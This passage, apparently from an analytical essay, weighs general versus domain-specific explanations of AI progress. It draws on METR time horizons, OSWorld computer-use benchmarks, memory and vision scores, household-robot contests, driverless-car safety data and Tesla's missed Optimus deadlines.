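Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and c is the chance of guessing the answer, which is zero unless the task is something like a multiple-choice question. The slope b measures how much harder tasks become as they get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's own software tasks, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

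Some benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which is not enough to determine both the slope b and the horizon h. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that reproduced the score. When it tried this method on its own software tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original estimates and always within a factor of two.

| Domain | Level in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
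|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming and software work | Horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months; about 3 for mock papers of a mathematics contest, about 4 for METR's software tasks |
| Computer use | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla's driver-assistance system) | Measured from the distance between human interventions | About 20 months |
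| Video understanding | Over 50% correct on hour-long videos | No meaningful horizon |

Video has no horizon estimate because longer videos were not much harder than short ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores would put its horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, but that figure would reflect the format of the questions more than any skill.

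The computer-use result is what the one-factor model predicts. In METR's formula, log₂ h represents capability and log₂ t represents difficulty, so equal progress in capability means an equal number of doublings of the horizon in every domain. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, which at four months per doubling is a lag of 21 to 27 months, in line with METR's estimate of about two years. Equal growth rates are only weak evidence of a common cause, though, since companies may have spent similar effort on both domains.

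Self-driving does not fit the parallel pattern. The software horizon doubles about five times for each doubling of the driving horizon, so the ratio between them grows about sixteenfold in that time. A domain bottleneck would produce this result, but the driving data are poor. They come from surveys and tracking apps, METR had to assume average speeds to convert distance into time, and Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they already trust it. METR also thought that Waymo, which did not publish comparable data, was probably far ahead of Tesla.

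METR called each individual estimate fairly noisy, and the one for computer use is among the least certain. OSWorld, the main benchmark, had only overall scores, so METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The human times are the lengths of recorded demonstrations, adjusted because people completed only 72% of the tasks. Benchmarks may also over-represent domains that are about to improve, since their designers want tasks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can easily train models on such tasks. METR did not know whether short-horizon domains would catch up or stagnate, because its data included so few of them, but it suggested that their horizons could grow from seconds or minutes to days or weeks within five years.

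### Short computer tasks

OSWorld is a 2024 benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop software. An AI agent, a model that acts through a series of steps, sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. In one task, the agent must duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. At launch, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best agent about 12%.

The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reported that the best systems in 2025 scored a little above 40% on OSWorld, where tasks took people a median of 112 seconds. By October of that year, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet had reached about 61%, according to AIGazine's *The Race to Human-Level Computer Use*. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, against a human score of 72.4%. A table that R&D World (2026) published in June gives 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos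 Preview. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists the top agent system at 90.2%.

Agents therefore went from a sixth of the human score to above it in about two years. This achievement is narrower than "human-level computer use" suggests. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a review of the benchmark, notes that most tasks need fewer than ten steps, many do not require a graphical interface, and success often depends on how the agent interprets an ambiguous instruction. The benchmark's maintainers also keep changing it, including a major update in July 2025, but the human score comes from the original 2024 version. It is unclear how people would score on the current version, but a lead of more than ten points is probably large enough that agents would still be ahead.

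### Did general models close the gap?

Developers knew early on that agents often clicked in the wrong place. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Some teams responded by adding a second, smaller model, with about 7 billion parameters, to find the right place on the screen. This remedy was specific to one domain, but poor clicking may not explain why agents did equally badly on WebArena, a set of website tasks in which they could read a page's underlying code.

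Small models trained specifically to operate screens can outscore much larger general ones. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists two such models with 8 billion parameters each, GUI-OWL-1.5 at 52.3% and EvoCUA at 46.1%. Qwen3-VL, a general vision and language model almost thirty times as large, scores 38.1%. A developer that wanted only a better OSWorld score could evidently get it more cheaply with specialised training than with a larger model.

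The leading companies combined both approaches. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had designed GPT-5.4 to perform well at many kinds of computer use, and the model scored 28 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2. Google first sold computer control as a separate Gemini 2.5 model. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that Google then built it into a general model. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4%, compared with 65.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. The best general models now beat the small specialists by a wide margin, which suggests that general capability matters too.

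Under the scoring rule adopted earlier, the bottleneck view gets credit for identifying the cause, because models reached the human score after developers had given them training aimed at the domain. Outsiders would need scores for the same model with and without that training to tell how much of the gain came from it. Comparing models from different companies cannot show this, because scores depend too much on the harness. For example, Wizwand lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6%, while OpenAI's own test gave 47.3%.

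### Jobs that take more than an hour

OSWorld's tasks were too short to show whether an agent could do a real piece of office work. Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore built *OSWorld 2.0*, a set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, some 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim by reading the company's guidelines, matching receipts in an inbox to charges on a bank statement, and finding an employee's details in an old report. It also has to handle a new email that changes the claim halfway through, and it is supposed to ask the user if the evidence conflicts.

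The test has two scores. The full-completion score counts a task only if the agent passes all of its checkpoints, of which there are about 27 on average. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints the agent passed. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at a cost of about $72 a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. Both models had scored around 80% on the original OSWorld.

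Agents completed a fifth of the tasks with a partial score of 55%. If they had failed checkpoints independently and at a constant rate, they would have needed to pass about 94% of them to complete that many tasks. They passed far fewer, so their failures must be concentrated in certain tasks, and the 55% score doesn't mean that an agent gets a little over halfway through the typical task. Clicking was no longer the main problem. Yuan and colleagues found that agents handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

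This result is close to what the parallel-growth idea predicts from METR's figures from the previous year. In March 2025 the computer-use horizon was two minutes, 50 times shorter than 100 minutes. If it doubled every four months, it would have reached about 27 minutes by June 2026. At that horizon, METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 gives a 25% chance of completing a 1.6-hour task, and the best agent actually scored 20.6%. If the horizon had stayed at two minutes, the formula would have given about 3%.

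The match is weaker than it looks because it depends on the assumed starting horizon. One minute would have given 15%, and four minutes 38%. Yuan and colleagues also report that agents often failed at tasks people find easy, so human time may be a poor measure of difficulty. Still, the calculation rules out stagnation and suggests that computer use kept pace with software fairly well after METR's study. It does not identify the cause, since companies were training for computer use throughout.

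Scores have risen since June, but it is unclear by how much. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, with 44.3% full completion. Another run of the same model at the same effort setting completed only 31.4%. Snorkel's page does not explain the difference, and the tracking site Steel.dev warns that the benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading. OpenAI reports results only for the part of the test that works offline, and Anthropic says it modified tasks and grading for its run of Claude Fable 5.1.

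GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on the offline subset. Its full-completion rate there could be much lower, so the score doesn't show that it nearly matches people. The results for Anthropic's models offer a somewhat cleaner comparison. The software company Vellum reports that, on the August release, Claude Fable 5 completed 36.1% of tasks, Opus 5 39.6% and Fable 5.1 41.7%.

General progress may explain much of this rise. Opus 5 also made a large gain on the ARC-AGI-3 games in July, and both tests reward an agent for keeping track of a changing situation over many steps. But other factors seem to have contributed too. MiniMax's M3 completed 4.6% of tasks and its M3.1 Flash completed 26.9%, a jump that seems too large for general progress between neighbouring versions. Neither Anthropic nor MiniMax has disclosed enough about its training to settle the question.

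Agents that do well in one environment may also falter in another. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that specialised agents can now do almost all of the simpler, single-app tasks in AndroidWorld, a test on simulated phones. In *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, Ellis describes a November 2026 test that covers six environments, including Windows, macOS, iPhones and Android phones. The test's developers still found large gaps between agents and people on long tasks.

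### Visual perception

Some early failures in computer use were failures of perception. For example, an agent might correctly plan to press "Save" but misjudge the button's position and click beside it. The rise in OSWorld scores is therefore indirect evidence that perception improved, at least for screens, which are flat, sharp and full of text.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured perception more broadly. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10%, based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. A system that matched a well-educated adult on all ten would score 100%. Visual processing, one of the ten, includes recognising objects, spotting anomalies, reasoning about shapes and producing images. GPT-4 scored 0% on it and GPT-5 scored 4%, out of a possible 10%.

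That rise came partly from OpenAI adding image input and output, which the original GPT-4 product lacked. No increase in general capability could have substituted for these additions, which fits the bottleneck view. But GPT-4V had image input in 2023 and still solved only a quarter of very simple picture puzzles, so something else must have improved by the time later models could find small buttons on a crowded screen.

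Simple tests try to separate seeing from knowledge. In the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), the model sees a drawing of a ball above some ramps and must work out which bucket the ball will roll into. Most people find this easy. In the four-axis model described earlier, the best AI models have probably passed average people on the axis that covers visual physics, but that axis also covers the ARC-AGI puzzles, which AI models usually receive as text. An AI model could therefore score higher on that axis by reasoning better, without seeing any better.

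Reading an analogue clock is another test of this kind. It takes no specialist knowledge, only an accurate judgement of two angles and of which hand is shorter. Training for it is unusually easy, because a program can draw a million clock faces and label each with the time. If a developer did that, a high score might show little more than that the model could read clocks. Better evidence for the general-factor view would be a model that learned from ordinary images and then read clocks, pressure gauges and bathroom scales equally well.

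Results on more realistic tasks are mixed. OSWorld 2.0 labels 45 of its tasks as requiring visual precision, such as rebuilding a part in design software. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2% on these and Claude Opus 4.7 had 43.9%, although Opus 4.7 completed more tasks over the whole benchmark. A single capability score would therefore have ranked the two models wrongly on one of these measures. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Review* reports that Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, which requires reading the screen many thousands of times, but the game is old and its graphics are simple.

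In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed vision, coding and reasoning among the areas in which its new models had improved. Simultaneous gains in all three are consistent with both views. Outsiders don't know what images the models trained on, so they cannot say, even tentatively, which view better explains the gain in vision.

### Long-term memory

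Hendrycks and colleagues scored the models on ten abilities. GPT-5's total was more than double GPT-4's, but it scored no higher on one ability that people use every day. Each score below is out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
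| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage means keeping new information from recent experience. The tests include recalling the gist of a story or film, repeating a short sequence exactly after a delay, carrying out a procedure when given its name, and applying a user's preferences later without a reminder. Retrieval means drawing on what the system already knows, and it covers how fluently the system produces ideas and how well it avoids inventing facts.

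The zeros for storage support the bottleneck view more directly than any of the evidence on computer use. Scores rose from 0 to 7 in reasoning and from 4 to 10 in mathematics, so the models' general capability had clearly grown, but storage stayed at 0. Storage is unlikely to have improved by an amount too small for the test to detect, because conversations with users do not change a released model's parameters, however well it reasons.

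Software around the model can save notes on what happened, written by the model or a separate program, and put the relevant parts into a later prompt. GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with this kind of context management, used within a single long game. Tech Jacks Solutions also lists persistent memory among Claude Fable 5's features. These tools work better with a stronger model because it is better at choosing what to save and how to use it later. General capability can therefore make up for part of the missing mechanism once developers have supplied the tools.

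Whether keeping notes counts as memory depends on the purpose of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure underlying abilities and avoid tasks that a system could solve by other means. An employer would probably care only that the assistant remembers last month's instructions. By that standard, a 2026 system with good notes should get a score above zero. But notes are a poor substitute for skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing which of a client's requests are urgent.

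Snorkel AI also hosts results from Continual Learning Bench, which measures whether agents get better over a series of related tasks. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest entry, an improvement of 0.196 in the benchmark's reward score, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.189. Both models came out early in the year, and perhaps nobody had entered newer ones. The agents do learn something from one task to the next. On OSWorld 2.0, however, they still lost track of constraints within a single job, where remembering them is easier than it would be a month later.

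### Which skills have caught up?

Here a skill has "caught up" if AI does at least as well as ordinary people on the test in question, and it is "catching up" if the gap has clearly narrowed.

| Skill | Position in late 2026 | Source of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Short computer tasks | Caught up, by March 2026 | Computer-use training and tools, together with better general models; shares unknown |
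| Computer work lasting an hour or more | Catching up, from 21% of tasks completed in June to between 31% and 44% | Not disclosed |
| Visual perception | Catching up, with large differences between tasks | Image input first; later causes not disclosed |
| Long-term memory | Still behind | Mostly notes and other software outside the model |

The placement of long computer work is the least settled. Two people completed each OSWorld 2.0 task while the designers were checking it, so the tasks are feasible, but those checks did not measure how often an ordinary office worker would pass all 27 checkpoints at the first attempt. If that rate is 60%, the best agents are much closer to people than their scores suggest. The placement of memory would change most quickly if a developer released a model that safely updated its own parameters as it worked, because the bottleneck view attributes the lag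 to the lack of that mechanism.

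## What can robots and driverless cars do in 2026?

Physical work, unlike work on a screen, requires a suitable body, and a robot can't practice with real objects faster than real time. By early 2026, driverless taxis and warehouse picking arms were in routine commercial use. Household robots could do many individual chores in demonstrations, but could do few of those chores reliably in unfamiliar homes.

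### Fourteen tasks on a five-stage scale

For Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded the best available robot on each of fourteen tasks. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat scripted movements or have a human operator. The scale has five stages:

- Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
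- Significant limits in the laboratory: individual skills work, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in the laboratory: robots have shown most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task for real, in a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, at proven value and to the required standards of safety and quality.

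Eleven of the tasks involve handling objects. Only one of these, picking and placing varied goods in a warehouse, had reached production by February 2026, and none was at the pilot stage. Seven of the eleven give a fair picture:

| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed compared with a person | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse goods | Production deployment | Over 99%, by roboticists' estimates | Close to human | Thousands of kinds of object, in a space arranged for the robot |
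| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in the laboratory | 95%, claimed by the maker | About 4 times slower | None shown |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the laboratory | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower for towels, at least 10 for jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | Often fails at the first try | Slow, with videos sped up as much as 10 times | New homes and objects, according to the maker |
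| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the laboratory | Not attempted; 100% for four rigid connectors in the open | 27 seconds per connector | None shown inside a case |
| Assembling furniture | Early research | No figure; a person drives the screws | No figure | None shown |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | No new recipes learned from a few examples |

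The grades are judgements, and some tasks have a stricter definition than others. To pass at cooking, for example, a robot has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, so a machine that made three fixed dishes perfectly would still fail. Many of the success rates also come from the companies that built the robots.

The grade depends on the setting as much as on the skill. The battery maker CATL says that its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, but no robot has tried to wire a PC, where space is tight and the parts are hard to see. In folding, a DYNA Robotics robot spent 24 hours on more than 850 napkins, with 99.4% success and no human help. The company's machines have also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, but no company has deployed a robot to fold the mixed contents of a family's laundry basket.

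### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 chores, graded bronze, silver and gold, that he thought robots could not yet do. They included using a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's interview with Holson, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

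"Completed" here means the robot could do the chore, not necessarily that it did so every time. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives averages of 52% for success rate and 72% for progress through a task. At a 52% success rate, a company needs only about two attempts on average to film a success. The company took these measurements itself, but an outsider chose the tasks, so the results are more informative than most demonstrations.

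The company used a robot foundation model, which is pretrained on broad data (images, text, video and robot recordings) and then adapted to control robots. It adapted the model to each chore separately, in most cases with less than nine hours of new recordings. Two of the gold-medal chores were impossible for the robot however well it was trained, because they required a better hand. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a tool.

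### Why transfer limits use more than speed

Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they do not think this is the main obstacle. A robot that takes three times as long but works 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in 6.7 hours, which is most of a shift. One that takes ten times as long does only two hours' worth, so long working hours largely make up for slowness only in the faster robots. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot works.

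Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, which means succeeding with new objects, places or tasks without retraining on them. A warehouse owner can keep the shelves, containers and lighting the same for years, but a household buys new pans and moves the furniture, and would not want to retrain a robot each time. Most demonstrations show a robot in the setting where it was trained. In a demonstration of a robot using a key, they noticed that it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock.

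Holson, by contrast, names reliability and safety as the biggest remaining problems. But he told Scientific American that the robot might fail on another table, in different lighting or with another sock, which are failures of transfer. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time in a test may do far worse in a different setting. He thinks each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data, so days of recording become weeks or months.

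Laundry and tidying provide the best evidence that robots can cross this gap. Physical Intelligence trained one model on recordings from about 104 homes, and in new homes it did almost as well as a model trained in those homes. But a new room may be easier for a robot to handle than a change in the task itself. Rivière and Denain found no tests of whether a robot that loads dishwashers can still do so when the machine is nearly full or food has dried onto the dishes.

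### Why one simulated test gives 89% and another 12%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists two robot benchmarks with very different results. On RLBench, which has 18 short tasks such as stacking objects, the best score rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4%. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of household activities, the best team in a 2025 contest fully completed 12.4%. The index's highlights call the second figure a score on "real household tasks" and contrast it with simulation. However, both benchmarks are simulations, so real friction and clutter do not explain the difference.

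Task length is a better explanation than a shortage of examples, since the household contest supplied 200 human demonstrations of each task and RLBench supplied 100. The contest's tasks took people 6.6 minutes on average and involved moving between rooms and using two arms. A robot that had to make 19 moves in a row, each with RLBench's 89.4% chance of success, would complete them all 12% of the time.

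But length is probably not the whole explanation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) divides the tasks of the following year's contest into 413 stages, or about four per task. A robot that succeeded at each of four stages 89.4% of the time would complete the whole task 64% of the time. A typical stage must therefore contain several moves, or be harder than an RLBench task, or both.

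In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the team that won in 2025 examined its failures on 15 of the 50 tasks. The robot sometimes did things in the wrong order. At other times it got into situations unlike any in the demonstrations and behaved oddly, or reached across a table when it should have gone round it. Short tasks barely test for these failures. The team did not consider task length a fundamental obstacle, because its robot often completed part of a long task, and these partial successes made up about half of its score.

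### From 12% to 48% in a year

The contest ran again in 2026, with results in November. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, whose team came second, give the official scores and compare the rules:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit, as a multiple of the average human time | 2 | 1.5 |
| Winner's rate of full completion | 12.4% | 48.2% |
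| Winner's score with partial credit | 26% | 68% |

This is a large gain under stricter time limits. It is also better evidence than a company's own trials, because the organisers run the leading entries on hidden variants of the tasks under the rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026). The second-placed system completed 38% of the 50 old tasks in its makers' tests, three times the previous winner's rate, so the gain is not explained by easier new tasks. The 2026 winning team, The North Star, had managed 7.6% the year before.

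Contest scores are weak evidence of how well robots would handle new chores. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) provides 20,000 human demonstrations, totalling 1,950 hours, of the same 100 tasks on which the robots compete. For example, a robot can learn to turn on a simulated radio from 200 demonstrations of someone turning on that radio.

Robots are also inconsistent. He and colleagues measured a 41% completion rate for their final system, but the figure rose to 79.5% when they counted the best result from any of their evaluations on each variant. The robot's software could evidently do many of the tasks that the final system failed. Some of the difference is luck, and some comes from combining versions that were good at different things, which a household with one robot cannot do.

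General-purpose models have also become competitive. In a test cited by He and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the simulated robot using notes it had prepared from the demonstrations, and completed 37% of the 100 tasks with one try at each. Including preparation, the average task took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens, whereas people needed about six minutes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) assumes a rough price of a dollar per million tokens, which puts the average cost at about $70 per task.

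### Real robots in late 2026

Independent measurements are scarce outside simulation. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robots are expensive and that someone has to put every object back after each trial. It also reports that at RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs, some teams signed up as judges but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The best figures for late 2026 therefore come from researchers' tests of their own systems.

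*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) comes from a Shanghai laboratory and a company that placed fourth and fifth in the household contest. They tested a real robot on 12 tabletop tasks, including storage, food preparation and tool use, with 20 trials of each. Their model succeeded in 57.9% of trials, compared with 26.7% for π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence. With 240 trials, the average is unlikely to be off by more than about six points by chance, but the researchers chose the tasks and ran the rival model themselves. The same design scored 94% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test of two-armed handling. The tasks differ, so the 36-point gap does not measure how much performance drops outside simulation, but it is a reason to doubt that a robot scoring 94% in simulation is nearly ready for a kitchen.

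GPT-6 Astra had similar difficulties when *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested it on eight real robot set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid. It was good at grasping objects on a table but struggled with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks. In simulation, allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success on one benchmark, because it noticed its mistakes and tried again. On real hardware it could not easily succeed by trying again, because motors have limits, some movements are unsafe, and some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, cannot be undone.

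### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have advanced much further. By late 2025, according to Stanford HAI, Waymo had roughly 2,500 driverless cars and gave about 450,000 rides a week in five American cities: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is about 26 rides per car per day. Waymo's paid rides in California rose from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week. Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese service with detailed figures, gave an estimated 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, up from 4 million in 2024.

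Waymo publishes its crash counts alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Up to September 2025, its counts for the separate types of crash add up to 94 with a reported injury, against about 501 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. The gap was widest for crashes between vehicles at junctions (8 against 198) and much narrower for rear-end crashes (44 against 76). The counts are large enough that chance cannot explain the difference. The human figure is weaker evidence because it is an estimate, and Waymo, which published it, has the most to gain from the comparison.

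Federal data look less favorable but are harder to interpret. American operators of automated cars reported 10 to 25 incidents a month when the regulator began collecting reports in 2021, and often more than 80 a month in late 2024 and 2025. Fleets became much larger over the same period, so the rise does not mean that the cars became more dangerous.

These services still rely on remote staff, who can take over when necessary, and they operate mostly where the weather is good. How much the staff matter depends on how often a car needs help. At Waymo's volume of 450,000 rides a week, one intervention per thousand rides would mean 450 a week, which a small team could handle, while one in ten would mean 45,000.

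### Did general-purpose models make driving possible?

The timing suggests that newer general AI methods were not the main cause of progress in driverless cars. Waymo was testing on public roads in 2009, more than a decade before GPT-4, and its driverless service already existed in 2023. Much of the change over the next two years was in the number of cars and rides. Stanford HAI describes driving models that combine language, vision and action, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, as a recent development in research. These models arrived too late to explain why the first services worked, though newer general methods may have helped the services expand.

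Driving also had inputs of its own, including data. One of the largest public collections of driving recordings, from Nvidia, contains about 1,600 hours. A fleet of 2,500 cars driving at the same time drives that many hours in under 40 minutes. Cars can record while they carry paying passengers, whereas robots learning household chores usually need someone to operate them by remote control for every hour of demonstration, and they earn nothing during that time.

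Driving and handling objects also differ in the sensors available. Nvidia's recordings combine cameras with radar and lidar, which uses laser pulses, so a car can directly measure its distance from an obstacle. The equivalent for handling objects would be touch, but Holson considers touch sensors expensive, delicate and far worse than cameras. Physical Intelligence's robots had no touch sensors in the Robot Olympics and judged force from camera images of their rubber fingertips bending.

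Operating in a few chosen cities also lets a company map the streets and test on them before it carries passengers. The deployment figures do not show how much data, sensors, maps and better models each contributed, because companies improved them all together. Still, most of this work was specific to driving, as the bottleneck view would predict.

### Why cars and warehouse arms came before housework

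Rivière and Denain argue that robots succeed where the environment is controlled or forgiving. In warehouses, which are controlled, Amazon's Vulcan robot picks goods from storage pods in an area without people and calls for help with the few items it cannot handle. Factories offer similar conditions. In a pilot at a BMW plant, a humanoid robot made by Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour.

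Small errors of position rarely matter when a robot is moving from place to place. It can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Moving around also doesn't require the robot to control contact forces, and skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world better than they do for handling objects.

This explanation fits delivery robots better than cars, because city traffic isn't controlled and a mistake at 50 kilometres an hour can kill someone. Cars benefit instead from repetition. A car does one job with the same few controls, on roads built to common standards, and every ride adds practice. A household robot would have to fold, scrub, pour and carry, and it might clean a particular kind of pan once a week, so it would get far less practice at each skill in any one home. Weak demand does not seem to be the obstacle, since Rivière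 and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000.

Human help is also easier to arrange when many similar robots work in similar buildings. A company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models has seen success rates rise with each new version, according to an account published by Physical Intelligence, but it still has a team that intervenes remotely. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked in offices and on campuses, also uses remote operators for many unusual situations. Such a team can watch over dozens of these robots, but it would have a harder job with dozens of different kitchens, where most of the problems would be new to both the team and the robot.

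## Which forecasts about the physical world failed?

Household robots and driverless cars arrived later than many company leaders had promised. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, missed a series of deadlines he set between 2022 and 2025 for humanoid robots and cars that drive without supervision. These misses are weaker evidence against the general-factor view than they seem, because most of the forecasts were product plans and hardly any were based on the idea that progress in general AI would carry over to robots. Sceptics also made mistakes, and one of their predictions failed within nine months.

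### Tesla's humanoid robot

Tesla announced its humanoid robot, Optimus, in August 2021. In January 2022, Musk told investors that it could be in production by the end of 2023 (Barrett, 2022, *Elon Musk says Tesla's Optimus robots can help solve the U.S. labor*). In June 2024, he expected at least a thousand Optimus robots to be working in Tesla's factories by 2025. Tesla claimed at the time that two were already doing factory tasks autonomously.

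Elon Musk raised the figure in January 2025. Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla aims to build 10,000 Optimus robots this year* (2025) quotes him as saying that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 that year. He thought a few thousand was more likely and expected those robots to do useful work. According to Fortune (2025), he had in mind boring jobs such as carrying sheet metal to the welding line, and his "very rough guess" was that other businesses could buy the robot from the second half of 2026.

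A year later, Musk admitted on an earnings call that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, Electrek reported. Tesla had built far fewer than 10,000. Musk said the robots were still learning and had done only a few simple tasks, according to heise online's *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive*. The production line in Fremont, California, started in October 2026, almost three years after the first deadline. The new target for customer deliveries is late 2027, more than a year after mid-2026, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

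Musk had a strong financial reason to be optimistic. On the January 2025 call he predicted that Optimus would make up most of Tesla's value and could bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue. Autocar's *Musk hits new levels of hype as Tesla earnings fall short* points out that Tesla's 2024 revenue from electric cars was $77 billion, less than a hundredth of that.

### Hands, factories or intelligence?

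The general-factor view is a claim about what AI can do. It would be in doubt if robots with adequate bodies still failed too often (a failure of reliability) or worked only in the place where they learned the task (a failure of transfer). Failures of hardware, production and regulation, such as a broken finger joint or a factory that opens late, bear on it only indirectly.

Musk has blamed Optimus's delays on nearly every kind of cause, most often the robot's hands. According to Teslarati, he said on an October 2025 earnings call that they were very difficult to design and produce. Longport, an investors' site, reported that he had given up that year's production target mainly because of them. A year later the hands were still the hardest part of the design. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that early output would be "agonizingly slow" because almost everything in the robot was new. A Russian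 report, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), adds that China was limiting supplies of the rare-earth magnets the robot needs.

He also named reliability, but the word has two meanings here. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) describes a robot that has to run for long periods without broken parts or frequent repairs. This requires durability, and a more intelligent robot would still wear out its gears. The article also reports that Tesla still had a lot of software work to do before Optimus could handle new tasks confidently, which is a problem of transfer.

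Musk's list may understate the software problem, because a company can blame its suppliers more comfortably than its own AI. How little Tesla's existing robots were doing in January 2026 suggests that it does. A shortage of robots explains why Tesla missed its production targets, but not why the ones it had already built did so little. Poor hands are probably not the whole explanation either, since carrying sheet metal requires less finger skill than most factory work.

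Tesla's use of its first production robots supports the same conclusion. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026) reports that the robots collect training data in an internal programme called Optimus Academy before Tesla gives them productive jobs. Musk explained that Tesla gets driving data from millions of cars but has no comparable fleet of Optimus robots. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, between 10,000 and 20,000 robots will practise a wide range of tasks at the academy.

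This is the bottleneck view, stated by one of the industry's most optimistic figures. Tesla needs robots to collect the data and needs the data to make the robots useful. Every delay in production therefore also delays training, which makes the causes harder to separate.

The plan is almost specific enough to judge by the scoring rule. Musk treats practice data as the missing input, plans to have 10,000 robots collect it, and expects the remaining problems to be solved around the end of 2027. If that many robots have practised by then and Optimus still cannot do unfamiliar jobs, practice data was not the only thing missing. But Musk has not said which jobs Optimus must do, or how often it has to succeed.

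### Unsupervised driving

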